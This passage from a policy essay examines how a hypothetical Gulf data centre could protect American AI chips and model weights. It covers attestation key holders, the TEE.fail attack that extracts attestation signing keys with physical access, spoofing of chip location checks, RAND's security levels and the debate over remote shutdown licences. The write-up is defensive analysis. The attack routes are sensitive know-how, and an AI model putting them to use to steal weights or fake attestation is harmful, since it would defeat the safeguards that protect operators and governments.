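5. If everything passes, the key server sends the key that decrypts the model, in a form that only the isolated memory on that server can open.
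6. The server decrypts the weights inside the isolated memory and begins to answer questions.

The ministry could add a response-time test to step 4 and withhold the key from any server that responded too slowly. A compliant cluster on a congested network would then sometimes fail to start.

The protection depends on who holds each key.

| Key | Holder | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's identity key | Nobody, if the chip works as designed | The chip uses it to sign its reports |
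| The key that signs chip certificates | The chip maker | Vouch for a chip as genuine |
| The key that signs firmware | The chip maker | Approve the low-level software a chip will load |
| The key that decrypts the model | The ministry | Release the weights or withhold them |
| Administrator credentials | The operator | Start and stop servers, but not read isolated memory |
| Door keys | The landlord, and the operator for the halls | Reach the hardware |

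The fourth row often differs in practice, because a cloud company can run the key server for its customer. If the hypothetical operator did this, the ministry would have little protection against the operator, however good the chips were. If the ministry holds the key itself, it must keep it safe, because losing the key would mean losing the stored model.

Everyone at the site has to trust the chip maker. If Nvidia vouched for a fake chip or approved harmful firmware, the ministry would still see a passing result. A host government worried about American pressure may want to run its own verification service with a copy of the approved values, but it would still rely on Nvidia's certificates.

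### What the chips are doing

A pass confirms how a machine started, not what it is used for. Nvidia's service checks the chip's firmware and configuration, and a tenant can run any program on top of them. If the whole server starts with a fixed program that only answers questions with one model, its measurements do show the limits of what it can do. That would work for a finished model that many users share, but cloud customers usually want to install their own software. The operator can record the measurement of an unfamiliar program but can't tell from it what the program does.

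*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes collecting evidence about the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Inspectors could later use it to test whether the cluster did the work that its operator declared. The paper mentions other approaches, including small chips that monitor traffic to an AI chip's memory, and devices that tap the network. It leaves open how to decide which work is acceptable. The proposal also does not cover finding computers that the operator never declared, so a Gulf operator could pass if it accurately reported its work on one cluster and hid another.

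These methods might suit an agreement in which the US government and a host government both wanted to know whether someone was training a large model. They would help less with a surveillance system, because even a complete record of its computing would not show whether a ministry had a lawful reason to search for someone's face in a crowd.

### What a landlord could still attempt

The landlord's staff can reach the machines, or could if they got past the operator's locks. They could then try to read signals passing between components, study a chip's power use, or open a chip and look for its key. Most of these attacks take skill and time next to an open server, so ordinary cameras, locks and seals do a lot to protect the cryptography.

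Recent research has weakened confidence in the hardware. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack on confidential computing in current Intel and AMD server processors. With physical access, control of the operating system and less than $1,000 of equipment, they obtained keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. They also showed that the attack could undermine the protection of work on Nvidia's chips, because those chips depend on the main processor beside them.

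An attacker who has such a key can make an untrustworthy machine look genuine. The ministry's key server might then send the model's key to the attacker. TEE.fail would be difficult for a guard with a stolen badge, who has no control of the operating system. A state that had seized the site would have the servers and could install its own operating system. Intel and AMD responded that they had not designed the products to stop attacks of this kind.

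Stolen keys would also defeat location checks. Tee and Happel warned in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) that someone with physical access might be able to extract the keys that chips use to answer timed signals. A thief could then use a computer in Abu Dhabi to answer on time for chips that had been sent to China.

Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, which a thief can't copy as easily as a number. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. But at the scale of the imaginary site, which has 50,000 chips, a similar system that was 99.9 per cent accurate would still misidentify about 50 in each round of checks. Inspectors would have to look at the racks holding those chips or ignore the warnings.

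Attestation is still useful because it stops an administrator abroad from quietly copying the weights and forces other attackers to get physical access to the hardware. But it protects the ministry better against the American operator than against the ministry's own landlord.

### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a model needs depends on who wants to steal it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

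| Level | The attacker it should stop | RAND's rough picture of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
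| 5 | A leading state's top priorities | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

In 2024, RAND considered the fifth level unattainable. Reaching it would require, among other things, completely isolated networks and new hardware that lets people query a model without exposing its weights. Some of the Diffusion Rule's conditions for weights, such as the limit on data rates, followed the same reasoning.

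Later assessments suggest that ordinary sites were still well short of RAND's upper security levels in 2025. That April, TIME reported that a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI had concluded that even the most advanced American AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese spying. The study relied heavily on interviews and was published with redactions, so outsiders could not check all of its evidence. In May, Anthropic tightened security for its most capable model's weights, but did not claim to stop states that targeted it specifically, which are the attackers in RAND's top two levels.

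No Gulf operator appears to have published a rating on this scale. CSIS judged G42's controls in 2024 to be consistent with normal commercial practice, and G42 has added measures since. Even so, anyone who claims that a shared site has reached the fourth level should have to prove it.

RAND's budgets also understate the host state's advantages at a foreign site. The host can get into a building in its own capital without spending a billion dollars. It can question local staff, compel the landlord to cooperate and delay American engineers at the airport. A determined host may be more dangerous to model weights on its own soil than another state with far better hackers.

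### Switching chips off from abroad

If the host state seized the imaginary site, location checks would correctly show that all 50,000 chips were still in the right country, but they could not stop the chips from running. This is why some people want American chips to have a remote off switch as well.

The simplest version is a signed command to stop the chip, which the state could block by cutting the network cable. A chip that needed regular permission to continue would be harder to keep running, because it would stop when the permission expired. According to Infobae, Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

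Requiring an operating licence for the chip goes further than the expiring model keys that OpenAI or Oracle might use at Stargate UAE. Local engineers could still load a different model after a key expired, but they couldn't use the chip at all without a licence. If licences lasted 30 days, a state that seized the chips could use them for up to a month. Shorter licences would reduce that time but make it more likely that a damaged cable would prevent renewal and stop the chips.

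In August 2025, Nvidia wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It argued that hackers could use them too and that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor".

Foster's licences would not be secret, since Congress would write them into law and every buyer would know about them. Nvidia's worry about hackers is harder to dismiss. Anyone who stole the key used to sign the commands could switch off chips used by hospitals, banks and armies in many countries at once. With expiring licences, an attacker could do the same by keeping the licensing service offline long enough.

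Supporters might reply that Nvidia already holds a similarly powerful key, because it signs the firmware its chips load. But operators decide when to install firmware, and careful ones test it on a few machines first. An off switch would be much less useful if operators could decline it.

Two parties could each hold half of the signing key, so that a thief would have to steal both halves. But if one party were the host government, it could seize the site and then veto a shutdown. If both were American, the split would still protect against theft but would not reassure the host.

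Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, asks whether other countries can accept the risks of American tracking and remote shutdown. Partner governments have reason to object, because Washington could shut down the chips in a trade dispute, or threaten to, and a government that has paid billions for a data centre might not be able to replace them for years. France would have particular trouble accepting this. S3NS has gone to great lengths to ensure Google can't stop its cloud from California, and a switch inside the chips would give another American company that power.

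The UAE's head of cyber security already wants protection to cover every vendor with remote access. His government would have to accept the switch in advance, knowing that Americans wanted it partly in case the UAE seized the site.

China has treated location tracking and remote shutdown as a single threat. In the summer of 2025, its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, had both (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied the claims. The version of the Chip Security Act that passed in committee, however, did not require remote disabling, according to ZDNet Korea. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, describes location checking as a small software addition to the readings chips already send.

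Washington has weaker ways to make seized chips less useful, such as withdrawing support. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told shareholders in June 2026 that smuggled data centres would fail because large AI data centres need "trusted hardware, software, networking, and continuing support", according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026). He had an interest in playing down smuggling, and a state with 50,000 chips could keep many of them running for years by taking parts from the rest. Losing support would still hurt most when the state tried to use the whole cluster as one machine, and it would not endanger a hospital in another country.
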